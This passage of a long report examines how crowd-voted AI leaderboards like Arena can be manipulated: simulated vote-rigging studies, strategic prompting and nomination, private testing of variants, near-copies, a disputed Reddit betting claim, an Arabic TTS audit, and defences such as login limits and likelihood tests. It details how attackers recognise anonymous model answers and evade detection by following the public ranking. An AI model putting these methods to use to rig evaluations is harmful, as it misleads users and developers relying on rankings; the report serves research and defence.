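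Arena's published error bars fit the formula fairly well. The three models in the earlier table had 4,273, 20,779 and 84,375 votes, for which the formula gives ±10.4, ±4.7 and ±2.3. Arena published ±10, ±5 and ±3. The formula's result is slightly too low for the model with the most votes, probably because it leaves out the uncertainty in the opponents' ratings. In the same table, Google's second model was 4 points behind its first, a gap that about 240 added wins would have closed.

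The rule's main simplification is that it holds opponents' ratings fixed. In the real calculation, each added win also shifts other models' ratings slightly. The rule also assumes evenly matched opponents, but a win raises a model's rating more when it is less expected. Beating an opponent that the model would beat nine times in ten adds only about a fifth as much as beating an equal. Leading models win more than half their battles, so they need more added wins for the same rise. A model with a 65% win rate over 20,000 battles would need about 750 added wins to rise 10 points, instead of 580.

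### Moving up from second, fifth and last place

Several research groups have simulated manipulation on copies of Arena's past votes, without altering a live ranking. Most of the attacks work because a program can often recognise which model wrote an anonymous answer.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* starts with a record of 1,670,250 votes by 477,322 users. The researchers added battles between randomly chosen models and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles. They assumed that the attacker's program could tell whether the target model was in a battle 95% of the time, and that the attacker did not vote when the model seemed to be absent.

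| Move | Votes the model already had | Added votes | Added votes as a share | Battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 3.5% | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 0.7% | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 6.6% | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 2,443 | 126 | 5.2% | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 15.6% | 24,000 |

To climb four places, the fifth-placed model needed about eight times as many extra votes as the last-placed model, mainly because it already had nearly twenty times as many votes. But the last-placed model needed more as a share of its own total, 16% compared with 7%. By the rule of thumb, the fifth-placed model rose about 23 points and the last-placed model about 54, so the models at the bottom were further apart. The last-placed model's real rise was probably even larger, because a win raises a model's score more when the model was expected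 to lose.

The simulation also provides a check on the rule of thumb. Lifting the second-placed model above the leader took 696 votes, which implies a gap of 12 points. Pushing the leader, which had 14,514 votes, down to second took 557 votes, which implies a gap of 13 points. For the other neighbouring pairs in the top five, the two estimates agree less closely but never differ by more than a factor of two.

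Moving a model one place in the top five took between 163 and 3,125 votes. The highest number was needed to push down the third-placed model, which already had 77,509 votes, more than any other model in the top five. A model with many existing votes takes more new votes to move up or down.

Occasional mistakes in recognising the target only slightly increase the number of votes needed. When the researchers lowered the program's accuracy from 100% to 90%, the votes needed to lift the last-placed model by 50 places rose from 1,246 to 1,383. These totals seem to cover only battles in which the target appeared. At an error rate of 5%, the attacker would also cast at least 2,000 mistaken votes for other models over 45,000 battles. Those votes would largely cancel out in the ranking but remain in the site's records.

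### Why there are so many more battles than votes

With 129 models equally likely to be selected, a given model appears in 2 of every 129 battles, or about one in 65, so casting 696 votes took 45,000 battles. At one battle a minute, one person would need a month of nonstop voting. With the 427 models that Arena listed in November 2026, the target would appear in about one battle in 214, and 696 votes would take about 149,000 battles.

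Arena shows new models more often, so an attacker needs fewer battles to reach them. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) used a program to send 100 prompts to the live site in October 2024 and vote on the answers. Two models that were released two days later supplied a fifth of the answers between them, so each appeared in about one battle in five. At that rate, an attacker would need only about 700 battles to cast the 140 votes that move a model with 5,000 battles past its error bar. The sample was small, and Arena may choose models differently now.

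The researchers voted for a tie every time to avoid affecting the ranking. A tie still moves the ratings of two unequal models slightly closer, but the site had already collected about two million votes, so 100 ties could hardly have made a visible difference.

### Votes in other models' battles

On a leaderboard of 129 models, an attacker who votes only in battles that include the target leaves more than 98% of battles unused. Min, Pang and colleagues found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) that votes in those other battles can also improve the target's ranking.

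The most direct method is to vote against the model ranked one place above the target, since each loss lowers that model's rating. A vote can also help the target by raising a model that the target has done well against. Suppose the target, T, has faced only model B, and each has won 50 battles, so the calculation gives them the same rating. B has lost to model C by 48 wins to 52, which puts C 14 points above both. If a manipulator adds five wins for B over C, B moves 3 points above C. T's rating stays equal to B's, so T also overtakes C, without having faced it.

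Min and colleagues simulated such voting on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. In each battle, the attacker chose the option that most improved the target's rating relative to the model directly above it. The targets started in around 92nd place on average.

| Battles | Places gained by voting only for the target | Places gained by voting in every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
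| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

Gaining five places took 5,000 battles instead of 20,000. The advantage was smaller for longer climbs. Gaining ten places took 20,000 battles instead of 35,000 to 40,000.

The attacker saves battles this way, but casts many more votes. In 20,000 battles the target appears about 310 times, so voting only for the target gained five places with about 310 votes. Voting in every battle took about 5,000 votes to gain as many, or roughly sixteen times the number. It also requires a program that can recognise every model, and it leaves more false votes for the site to find. (Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, while *Exploring and Mitigating* counts only the battles in which the attacker votes for or against the target.)

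The target rose by five or six places even when it never appeared in a battle. A site that shows a model less often to protect it therefore doesn't stop an attacker from changing its place by voting on other models.

Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's ranking, but models near the top moved much less than those in the middle. Among 22 other models, including many of the best known, voting in every battle raised a model by about two places on average, while voting only for the target raised it by about one. The models in third, fourth and fifth place rose by one place at most.

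Adding 100,000 honest votes during the attack reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place, because these votes diluted the false ones instead of opposing them and made up only about 6% of all recorded votes.

These results assume that the attacker knows which models are in each battle. In a more realistic test, with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the researchers used a recognition program that identified the right model about 79% of the time on new prompts. Four target models rose by an average of five places when the attacker had the full voting record, and by three when it had only the public ratings. Voting only for the target raised its rank by about two places, even with perfect recognition.

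### Choosing the prompts or adding models

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of manipulation on a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. In strategic voting, the manipulator chooses votes to help a target model. In strategic prompting, the manipulator asks the kinds of questions that the target answers well. In strategic nomination, the manipulator adds other models to the leaderboard to make the target look better.

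| Manipulation | Limit in the simulation | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, with the best vote calculated for each battle | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Voting, with a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Prompting | 10,000 battles | 15 places |
| Nomination | 10 copies of one model | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both limits | 45 places |

The simple rule was to vote for the target when it appeared and for the weaker model when it did not. It required far less computing than calculating the best vote each time, and it worked better near the top of the ranking. Fifteen models reached the top five with it, compared with eight when each vote was calculated.

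The table lists the largest gain any model made, and most models gained less. When the researchers calculated the best vote each time, 23 of the 55 models rose by more than ten places. Gains of two or three places were much easier, taking fewer than 2,000 votes, under 2% of the total. The 45-place gain was exceptional, since only nine models rose by more than ten places when the researchers combined nomination and prompting.

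For voting and nomination, the best predictor of a model's gain was the number of models rated up to 50 points above it. When many models have similar ratings, a small rise in one model's rating can move it past several others. On 22 November 2026, 11 points separated third place from tenth on Arena's text leaderboard. By the rule of thumb, a tenth-place model with 5,000 battles would have needed about 160 added wins to match the third-place model's rating.

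A voter can use strategic prompting without recognising any model. Someone promoting a model that is unusually good at Hungarian can write prompts in Hungarian and vote sincerely for the better answer. In the simulation, Hungarian prompts lifted one model from 33rd place to 18th.

That gain may be overstated. Fleisig and colleagues chose each model's best language from those with at least 20 battles, then added copies of battles already in the record. If a model had won most of its 20 battles in a language partly by luck, the simulation would copy those lucky wins hundreds of times, but new battles would not repeat the luck. Consistent with this, models whose best language had fewer battles tended to gain more places. But when the researchers grouped prompts by broad traits, such as whether they involved mathematics or creativity, the largest gain was still 14 places. Luck is a less likely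 explanation there because each group should contain many more battles.

Strategic nomination works because a model's rating depends on which opponents it faces. If every pair of models meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks them by their average share of wins against all the others. Suppose model A beats model C in 70% of their battles and model B beats C in 50%, but B does slightly better than A against everyone else. Adding ten copies of C multiplies the weight of A's advantage by eleven and can put A ahead of B without anyone casting a false vote. In the simulation, one model rose from 19th place to 4th, although gains of one to seven places were more typical.

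The manipulator must be able to get the extra models onto the leaderboard, which excludes most outsiders. A similar effect can arise unintentionally. When Fleisig and colleagues removed all the models of one family, such as Anthropic's Claude models, some of the remaining models shifted by up to four places relative to one another. Part of this was due to the loss of data, since removing the same number of battles at random also moved some models.

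### How the number grows with the leaderboard

Fleisig and colleagues also tested how the number of votes needed depends on the size of the dataset. They varied the dataset from a quarter of its real size to double and manipulated about 10% of the battles each time. The largest gain from strategic voting showed no significant trend as the dataset grew, so the number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Prompting and nomination became slightly easier as the dataset grew.

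To build datasets of more than 100,000 votes, the researchers drew repeatedly from the same battles, which kept each model's win rate, and therefore the gaps between ratings, roughly unchanged. The rule of thumb predicts that the number of votes needed grows in proportion to the total whenever those gaps stay the same, so these larger datasets favour a linear result. The smaller datasets are better evidence, because a random quarter of the votes resembles what a smaller leaderboard would have collected.

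Gaining a place on a large leaderboard may be easier than the linear result suggests, because the gaps between models change as real users vote and new models join. When two models are equally good, like evenly matched options in a poll, the number of added wins needed to close the gap grows only with the square root of the number of battles. New models also leave less space between neighbours. Linear growth is a good guide when one model is clearly better than the other.

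Fleisig and colleagues expect their results to apply best to Arena's specialised leaderboards, such as those for code and search, which have around 100,000 votes each. They say the text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, and Arena counted over 9.2 million in November 2026. If gaining two or three places always takes false votes equal to 2% of the total, it would take 2,000 on a specialised leaderboard and about 185,000 on the text leaderboard.

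The difference is smaller if the attacker votes only for the target, because the text leaderboard divides its votes among many more models. Each vote involves two models, so 9.2 million votes across 427 models average about 43,000 battles per model. A leaderboard with 100,000 votes and 55 models averages about 3,600. By the rule of thumb, a 10-point rise takes about 1,250 votes on the text leaderboard and 105 on the smaller one, a ratio of 12 to 1.

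The attacker also has to wait longer for the target to appear on the leaderboard with more models. If every model is equally likely to be selected, a 10-point rise takes about 266,000 battles on the text leaderboard, about 92 times the roughly 2,900 needed on the smaller one. The number of models doesn't affect these figures if total votes stay the same. Doubling the 
number of models halves the votes each one has, but also doubles the battles between the target's appearances.

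These averages overstate how well the most visible places are protected, because a new leader may have only a few thousand votes and appear often. Arena also publishes rankings for categories within the text leaderboard. On 22 November 2026, the ranking for prompts about software and IT services had 3.1 million votes, a third of the total, and its top two models were 1 point apart. If a third of the second-placed model's votes were in this category, it had about 6,900 there and needed about 20 added wins to draw level. Because Arena rounds the ratings, the real gap could have been almost 2 points, which would take about 40 wins to close.

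### Random votes and removed votes

A ranking can also change without manipulation, because some visitors vote carelessly. Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes in a set of about 55,000 Arena votes covering 64 models with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, another fell five, and the third did not move. All three were well below the top and together appeared in fewer than a tenth of the battles, so their ratings were already imprecise.

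When Zhao and colleagues instead assumed that 10% of the votes were adversarial, all three models rose, with the smallest rise being four places and the largest at least nine. Random votes can move a model about as far, but a manipulator who casts them cannot choose whether it rises or falls.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. Checking every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. The recalculation confirms every change they report, but the method may miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the top model.

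| Dataset | Votes | Votes removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena (models that search the web) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| WebDev Arena (web design) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, the two removed votes were losses by the second-ranked model, a version of GPT-4, to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Losing to a model ranked that far below lowers a rating nearly twice as much as losing to an equal. Removing the two votes moved this version into first place, ahead of another version of GPT-4, so the leader's advantage must have been tiny.

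Changing first place took the fewest removals in the largest dataset in the table and the most in the smallest, so the number of votes alone is a poor guide to how secure first place is. Huang and colleagues found that sensitivity to removals depended on the gap between ratings, and the version of GPT-4 in second place had been in more battles than any other model.

They suggest that MT-bench was more stable because it used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. It also compared only six models, which may have left a wider gap between the top two. Even in basketball, where results do not depend on opinion, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

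An outsider cannot delete other people's votes from Arena, and the researchers could identify the two decisive votes only after analysing the whole record. An attacker could have a similar effect by voting against the leader in battles with weak opponents, but would first have to find such battles. On a leaderboard with 64 models, the leader appears in about one battle in 32, so finding two against weak opponents might take around a hundred battles.

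## Suspected vote-rigging and other influence on live AI leaderboards

Outside simulations, evidence that anyone has rigged an AI leaderboard is scarce. The best-known claim comes from a bettor who boasted about it.

### The Reddit claim

In early 2025 a Reddit user claimed to have moved Arena's ranking by voting with a Python script, and to have made money by betting on the result on Polymarket, where even the narrowest lead pays in full. Commenters put the profit at $10,000 or $15,000. The user also guessed that companies such as Google were doing the same. An account in the name of Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products, replied that Google was not.

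Arena denied that the attack had worked. Its staff said that the site's protections, including CAPTCHAs, would stop a Python script, and that an attacker might not notice when the site discarded the votes. They promised to release a test showing that this kind of attack fails. The post then disappeared. One commenter said Arena had asked for its removal, and thought the claim deserved discussion even if it was wrong.

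The pseudonymous writer Gwern noticed that Arena never said it had blocked this particular attack, although the author had given enough detail for its staff to find it. In Gwern's experience, when an organisation responds to a reported hack by listing its defences and demanding that the report come down, the hack has usually succeeded. Another commenter thought Arena had simply assumed its protections worked.

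These are reasons to doubt the denial, but they don't confirm the claim. The profit doesn't either, because the chosen company could have come first without any false votes. The attack was at least feasible. In one simulation, lifting the second-placed model to first took about 700 votes spread over 45,000 battles, which a script could manage if the site failed to stop it. The matter remains unsettled, though comparing the author's log of votes with Arena's list of discarded votes could settle it.

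In January 2025, Arena stated that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking, though it would not have known about any attack that its filters missed.

Arena's later records, including its changelog up to 26 October 2026, contain no confirmed case of vote-rigging. In July 2025 Arena labelled just under 4% of votes as coming from conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity. Many of those users were probably just curious, and a manipulator who can recognise a model's style does not need to ask. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with anomalous voting patterns, but it described those votes as arbitrary, not as attempts to help a particular model.

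### A speech model that won 91 of 92 battles

The Arabic TTS Arena, a smaller leaderboard, published more about a suspicious burst of votes. The Riyadh company Navid runs the leaderboard, which ranks text-to-speech models, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi AI firm launches community-driven Arabic TTS leaderboard*. Visitors enter an Arabic sentence, listen to two models read it and choose the better reading.

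On 23 July 2026 a model called Audar-TTS-V1-Pro won 91 of its 92 battles. Users had complained that highly rated voices didn't match their experience, and the organisers began an audit. Rashad writes in *On the integrity of the Arabic TTS Arena leaderboard* that the pattern at first looked like manipulation. A proposed filter would have dropped Audar from second place to fifteenth.

The organisers then ran all the board's prompts through a program that identifies Arabic dialects. Nearly two-thirds of the votes were on prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and writing, where a model called AIC TTS led. Different models led for Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine and Maghrebi Arabic. Audar did especially well on Saudi and Gulf prompts, so the organisers judged the votes legitimate and kept all 6,622 votes on the board. They also added a separate ranking for each dialect and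 more test sentences from different regions.

Dialect is a plausible explanation. A listener from Riyadh may reject a clear voice because it has the wrong accent, and a link shared in one office could bring in many such listeners on the same day. Appeals for voters are normal on a new leaderboard. In March 2026, *Arabic TTS Arena* (Ashraf, 2026) invited a mailing list of Arabic language researchers to vote, without recommending any model.

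But 91 wins out of 92 is extreme even for a model with a real advantage. If Audar had a 90% chance of winning each battle and the votes were independent, it would do that well in about one of every 1,400 sets of 92 battles. With a 95% chance, it would do so in about one of every 20. A 95% win rate corresponds to a lead of more than 500 Elo points.

The votes may not have been independent, since one person with a strong preference for Gulf voices could have cast most of them. The result would then be less surprising, and the votes could still be honest, but they would reflect one listener's taste. A manipulator could produce the same record. Synthetic voices are often distinctive enough to recognise by ear, and someone who wanted Audar to win could have typed Gulf sentences to help it, much as Fleisig and colleagues simulated with Hungarian prompts.

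The best test would be Audar's record on Gulf prompts on other days, with other listeners, but Rashad acknowledges that this result is uncertain because there is too little data. Without a clearer result, the argument is partly circular, because much of the evidence that Audar is good at Gulf Arabic comes from the suspected votes.

Votes in battles without Audar could provide another test. If the site chose evenly among 15 models, Audar would appear in 2 of every 15 battles, so 92 appearances would take about 690 battles, equal to roughly a tenth of all the votes on the board. Honest visitors would have voted in many of the roughly 600 battles without Audar, while a manipulator might have skipped them or voted at random. The audit makes an honest explanation credible but doesn't rule out an attack.

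If the votes were false, the new dialect rankings don't remove the problem. If the four regional dialects shared the remaining third of the votes equally, each would have about 550. The disputed battles could then make up a sixth of the Gulf ranking, compared with 1.4% of the whole board.

The case also shows how much a few votes can matter on a small leaderboard. At least 15 models shared 6,622 battles, so the average model had been in at most about 880. If a model has won half of 800 battles, another 91 wins and one loss raise its score by about 35 points. If it has won half of only 200, the same day's results raise its score by about 111 points. On Arena's text leaderboard, where the average model has had about 43,000 battles, they would add less than one point.

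### Close races on other boards

Arena reports more than 82 million votes across all its boards, but some individual boards have far fewer votes and very close scores at the top. On 10 February, its image-to-video board listed 396,333 votes on 33 models (Arena, 2026). A model from xAI led with 1,402 points, one point ahead of a model from Google that had 8,979 votes. By the rule of thumb, the Google model would have needed about 26 added wins to close that gap, or about 50 if the gap before rounding was almost two points.

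While Arena ran its video leaderboards on the chat service Discord, it let people vote on videos that somebody else had requested. It revealed the models' names after two votes and counted only the votes cast before the reveal. Friends on the same server could therefore have voted on the same videos, although Arena reports no case of this. By March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt could vote.

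TTS Arena, the English-language board for synthetic speech, looks for groups of accounts that share a connection or device and favour the same model, according to its *Voting* page, which reports no incidents. Boards rarely publish audits as detailed as Navid's, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that their votes are genuine.

### Private testing

An AI developer can raise its rank without false votes. Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under invented names and see how visitors rate them, so a developer can enter several variants of one model and release only the highest-scoring one.

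*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, brought this practice to wide attention in April 2025. The researchers recorded battles on the live site from January to March that year and worked out which company had made each anonymous model. They found 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included the board for questions about images. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

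Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because each rating includes some luck and the developer keeps the highest. A rating from n battles against equal opponents has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points. On average, the highest rating among equally good variants exceeds their true strength by 0.56 standard deviations with two variants, 1.54 with ten, and 2.25 with fifty. These figures assume independent, normally distributed errors.

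| Equally good variants | Average gain after 1,000 battles each | Average gain after 3,000 battles each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

The Cohere-led team also tested the effect on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

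LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the error bars of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, since two identical models with error bars of about 20 points each would differ by about 12 points on average. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise.

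The size of the benefit is harder to establish. The Leaderboard Illusion gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. These figures cannot both be right if the variants differ by the same amount. LMArena objected that the result depended on the amount of variation chosen for the simulation, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena's figure is more credible for variants of equal quality, because it is close to the 14 points in the table.

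LMArena called such gains minimal, but 11 points separated third place from tenth on its text leaderboard in November 2026. The advantage fades as new votes arrive. If a variant's rating is 14 points too high after 3,000 test battles and the site continues to count those battles, another 3,000 should halve the error. The inflation is therefore greatest at launch, when the most people are looking.

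When variants differ in quality, private testing also helps a developer find the better one, and new votes don't erase that advantage. LMArena regards this as a benefit of the site. It is a benefit if the variant that Arena's visitors prefer is also better for other users, but it may not be. In April 2025, Meta announced second place on Arena for Llama 4 Maverick, citing an experimental version tuned for conversation. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd.

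The two sides also disagreed about who could use private testing. The Leaderboard Illusion calls it an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. LMArena answered that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Small laboratories may still not have known they could enter a dozen variants at once, and LMArena promised to make that option explicit. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard and LMArena depends on developers to supply models.

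LMArena also proposed that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, LMArena introduced a similar "preliminary" label for any model that had been tested anonymously.

### Access to voters' prompts

A developer that runs its model on its own servers also receives a visitor's prompt from every battle. It can use these prompts to learn what Arena's visitors ask and train its next model accordingly. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to rely on public data or request a fifth of its model's prompts.

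The Leaderboard Illusion estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On at least one day, a Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of battles, while the highest share for any model from the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Entering more variants also brings in more prompts. Cohere's share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three.

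LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often to make the site more useful to visitors, and that the largest companies have many of the best models. It also disputed the study's figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Much of that disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the study's total to 38.6%.

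To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained versions of a model on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how human visitors would vote. The study reports a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena ranking, but that figure describes models in general, and a model trained specifically on Arena data could gain more on the test than in votes by people. The experiment shows that the data helps with Arena-style questions, but it doesn't show how many places a model would gain on the leaderboard.

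Developers can now also buy information about voters' preferences, because the analysis that Arena sells them draws on visitors' feedback, as IT之家 reported.

### Near-copies

A developer can also enter several near-copies of a model. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, compare each copy to a lottery ticket, because it gives the developer another random score and the developer can advertise whichever copy ranks highest. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, about 36%.

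A new copy also becomes an opponent for every other model, which can help or hurt the original. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect is small when there are enough models and votes. An extra copy then benefits the developer whenever the model has a real chance of winning a ranking that the developer cares about and is not already sure to win. With unlimited votes, all the copies would get the same rating and the advantage would disappear.

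To estimate the effect, the researchers treated Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes. With one copy, some models gained seven or more places. Gains were larger for models with many close rivals and in rankings with 30 or fewer votes per pair of models, such as those for coding and expert-level prompts. The top model would have beaten the 20th-ranked model in only 58% of battles, so a little luck could move a model many places.

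The simulation included only honest votes and assumed that Arena's statistical model was exactly right. It did not test whether any developer had entered copies for this purpose. Developers often have good reasons to list several versions. In July 2026, for example, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text ranking at two settings, "high" and "max". Customers may want to compare such settings, but if the two perform almost equally well, the developer still gets two chances at a high rank.

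Detecting copies is difficult because a developer can make small changes to each one. Hays and colleagues therefore propose that developers rank their own models in advance, and that no model be allowed to score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose the developer of the two identical Aya models had to name the better one before the vote. If the developer named the copy that went on to score 1,069, that copy would keep its score. If the developer named the other, both would receive 1,052. With an even chance of each, the developer's best score would average 1,060.5, the same as the average for a single copy.

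The proposal has a weakness when one model competes in more than one ranking. A developer might rank its slightly weaker open-weight model first, so that an unluckily low score for its stronger closed model could not lower the open model's position in the open-weight ranking. Hays and colleagues suggest calculating the correction separately for each leaderboard to remove this incentive.

### Who can use each method

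| Method | Who can use it | Main cost | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| False votes | Anyone who can recognise the model's answers | Accounts, a recognition program and the risk of exposure | About 700 votes to move from second to first in one simulation |
| Prompts that suit a model | Anyone, if the board counts typed prompts | Time or a voting program | Up to 15 places in a simulation |
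| Private testing | Developers with several unreleased variants | Building and running the variants | About 11 points, by LMArena's estimate |
| Training on visitors' prompts | Developers that receive enough of them | Training a model | Large gains on ArenaHard; unknown on Arena |
| Near-copies | Developers that can list several versions | Running each version | Seven or more places for some models in a simulation |

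Developers can also add unrelated models that make their own look better, the strategic nomination that Fleisig and colleagues simulated.

Private testing can replace many false votes for a developer. By the rule of thumb, raising a model with 3,000 battles by 11 points takes about 95 added wins. An outsider would have to find those battles on a board with hundreds of models, recognise which answers came from the model, and avoid the filters. A developer usually has several variants left over from training, and Arena's rules allow it to test them.

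Running the variants costs little. If 27 variants each appear in 3,000 battles, with one answer per battle, they produce 81,000 answers. These would cost about $200 at the quarter of a cent per answer that researchers paid for commercial models in an earlier study, although long answers from newer models can cost much more. Visitors do the most expensive part, reading and judging tens of thousands of pairs of answers, for free.

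## Defences and what they cost honest voters

Besides making accounts harder to get and actions harder to perform, a site can accept false votes and reduce their effect by removing them later or counting votes differently. Most of these measures also affect honest visitors, who receive nothing for voting and can easily leave.

### Accounts, limits and prompts

The table applies the attack-cost formula to the simulated attack that lifted a model from second place to first with 45,000 prompts. An account costs 26 cents, the average price of an American phone verification, except in the row that uses the Japanese price of $4.93. The price of one cent for solving a CAPTCHA is invented.

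| Defence | Accounts needed | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $440 |
| CAPTCHA for every prompt | 1 | $890 |
| Login, 100 prompts per account | 450 | $557 |
| Login, 10 prompts per account | 4,500 | $1,610 |
| The same, with accounts at $4.93 | 4,500 | $22,625 |
| A new prompt for every battle | 1 | $99,000 |

A login page can require an email address, a social media profile or a phone number. Most honest visitors already have one, so they don't need to get one, while an attacker needs a new one for every account. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* warns that people may also use the site differently if they are no longer anonymous. For example, they might stop asking about an illness or a legal problem, which would make the ranking a poorer measure of how models handle such questions.

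Requiring a login can also make an attack easier if it drives honest visitors away. By the rule of thumb, a model with 20,000 battles needs about 580 added wins to rise 10 points. If half the honest visitors leave, the model will have only 10,000 battles and need only about 290 added wins. In that case, requiring a login protects the ranking only if it more than doubles the effort each false vote takes.

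The same paper suggests basing a limit per account on how much honest people use the site, such as the median number of prompts. Users in its Arena data cast only 3.5 votes on average, so a fairly low limit would not affect most people. But a limit at the median could stop up to half of all users at some point, including the enthusiasts who probably supply most of the votes. A daily limit would restrict them less, but it would also restrict a patient attacker less, who could send 45,000 prompts in 30 days from 150 accounts allowed ten a day each. Eurovision cut its limit from 20 votes to 10 per payment method for the same purpose, but people with several payment methods could still cast more.

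Requiring a new prompt for every battle costs the attacker far more than any other defence in the table. The attacker trains a program to recognise each model's answers to one particular prompt, so every new prompt requires collecting new answers, at about $2.20 per prompt. A developer avoids this cost if it can recognise its own model's answers another way, for instance by a hidden statistical pattern in the wording. Fleisig and colleagues also identified models without training a program for each prompt. In their test, where a quarter of the answers came from the target model, more than 80% of their program's most confident guesses were right for most open-weight models, and about 40–50% for commercial ones.

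Arena uses a milder version of this defence. Since July 2025 it has kept only a limited number of votes on the most common 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. An attacker who spread 45,000 battles over 200 prepared prompts would send each one 225 times and probably lose most of those votes. Honest visitors who type a popular question can lose their votes too.

### Testing whether a user votes like other people

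A site can also look for false votes after people have cast them. If it closes an account after 50 suspicious votes, the effect is much the same as a limit of 50 votes that applies only to suspicious users. *Exploring and Mitigating* proposes a test with four steps:

1. From past votes, the site estimates how often honest users prefer each model to each of the others.
2. For the user in question, it multiplies the probabilities of all the choices that the user made. The product, L, is the chance that an honest user would have voted in exactly this way. The site converts it to a score, T = −2 ln L, which is higher for less likely records.
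3. It simulates many honest users and calculates a score for each.
4. It flags the real user if fewer than 1% of the simulated users score as high or higher.

Suppose a user has voted in 20 battles, and in each one honest users prefer the stronger model 80% of the time. An honest user would typically choose the stronger model 16 times, which gives a T of 20.0. A random voter would choose it about 10 times, which gives a T of 36.7. Only about 26 in 10,000 honest users would score that high, so the site would flag the random voter.

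With a threshold of 1%, the test flags up to 1% of honest users by design. Among the 477,322 users in the paper's data, that could be almost 4,800 people. If the test also caught all 450 accounts of an attacker, about 91% of the flagged accounts would belong to honest users. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because many people vote too few times to produce a record unlikely enough to be flagged.

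Losing 1% of honest votes at random would hardly affect a large ranking, but the test is most likely to flag people whose tastes differ from the majority's, such as those who use the site in a language in which the models rank differently. The organisers of the Arabic TTS Arena nearly made this mistake when they considered filtering out votes that they later attributed to dialect.

The test can also miss an attacker who votes for the target whenever it appears and for the higher-ranked model in every other battle. Someone who picks the higher-ranked model in all 20 battles of the example has a T of only 8.9, the lowest possible, so the test does not flag them. On a board with many models, the target appears so rarely that the false votes barely change T. In the paper's experiments, the test could detect attackers who voted at random in the other battles, but those who followed the public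 ranking easily avoided detection. Flagging people who agree with the ranking too consistently would create more false alarms, since about one honest user in 87 would choose the higher-ranked model all 20 times.

Requiring people to vote in every battle they start gives a site more evidence to test for manipulation. Fleisig and colleagues recommend preventing users from viewing many comparisons without voting. Such a rule would not slow an attacker down. In the simulations for *Exploring and Mitigating*, attackers who voted at random or for a tie when they did not detect the target model needed 192,000 to 196,000 battles to lift it from fifth place to first, compared with 206,000 for those who abstained. Honest visitors with no preference would have to guess or leave.

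### Publishing slightly altered ratings

An attacker can imitate honest voters by following the public ranking only if that ranking is accurate. *Exploring and Mitigating* therefore proposes that the site add random noise to the ratings it publishes and keep the true ones secret. Honest visitors, who don't know which models they are comparing, still vote according to the answers. Someone who follows the published ranking will vote differently from them wherever the noise has changed the order.

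The site then compares two explanations for a user's votes:

Λ = P(these votes, if the user follows the published ratings) / P(these votes, if the user is honest)

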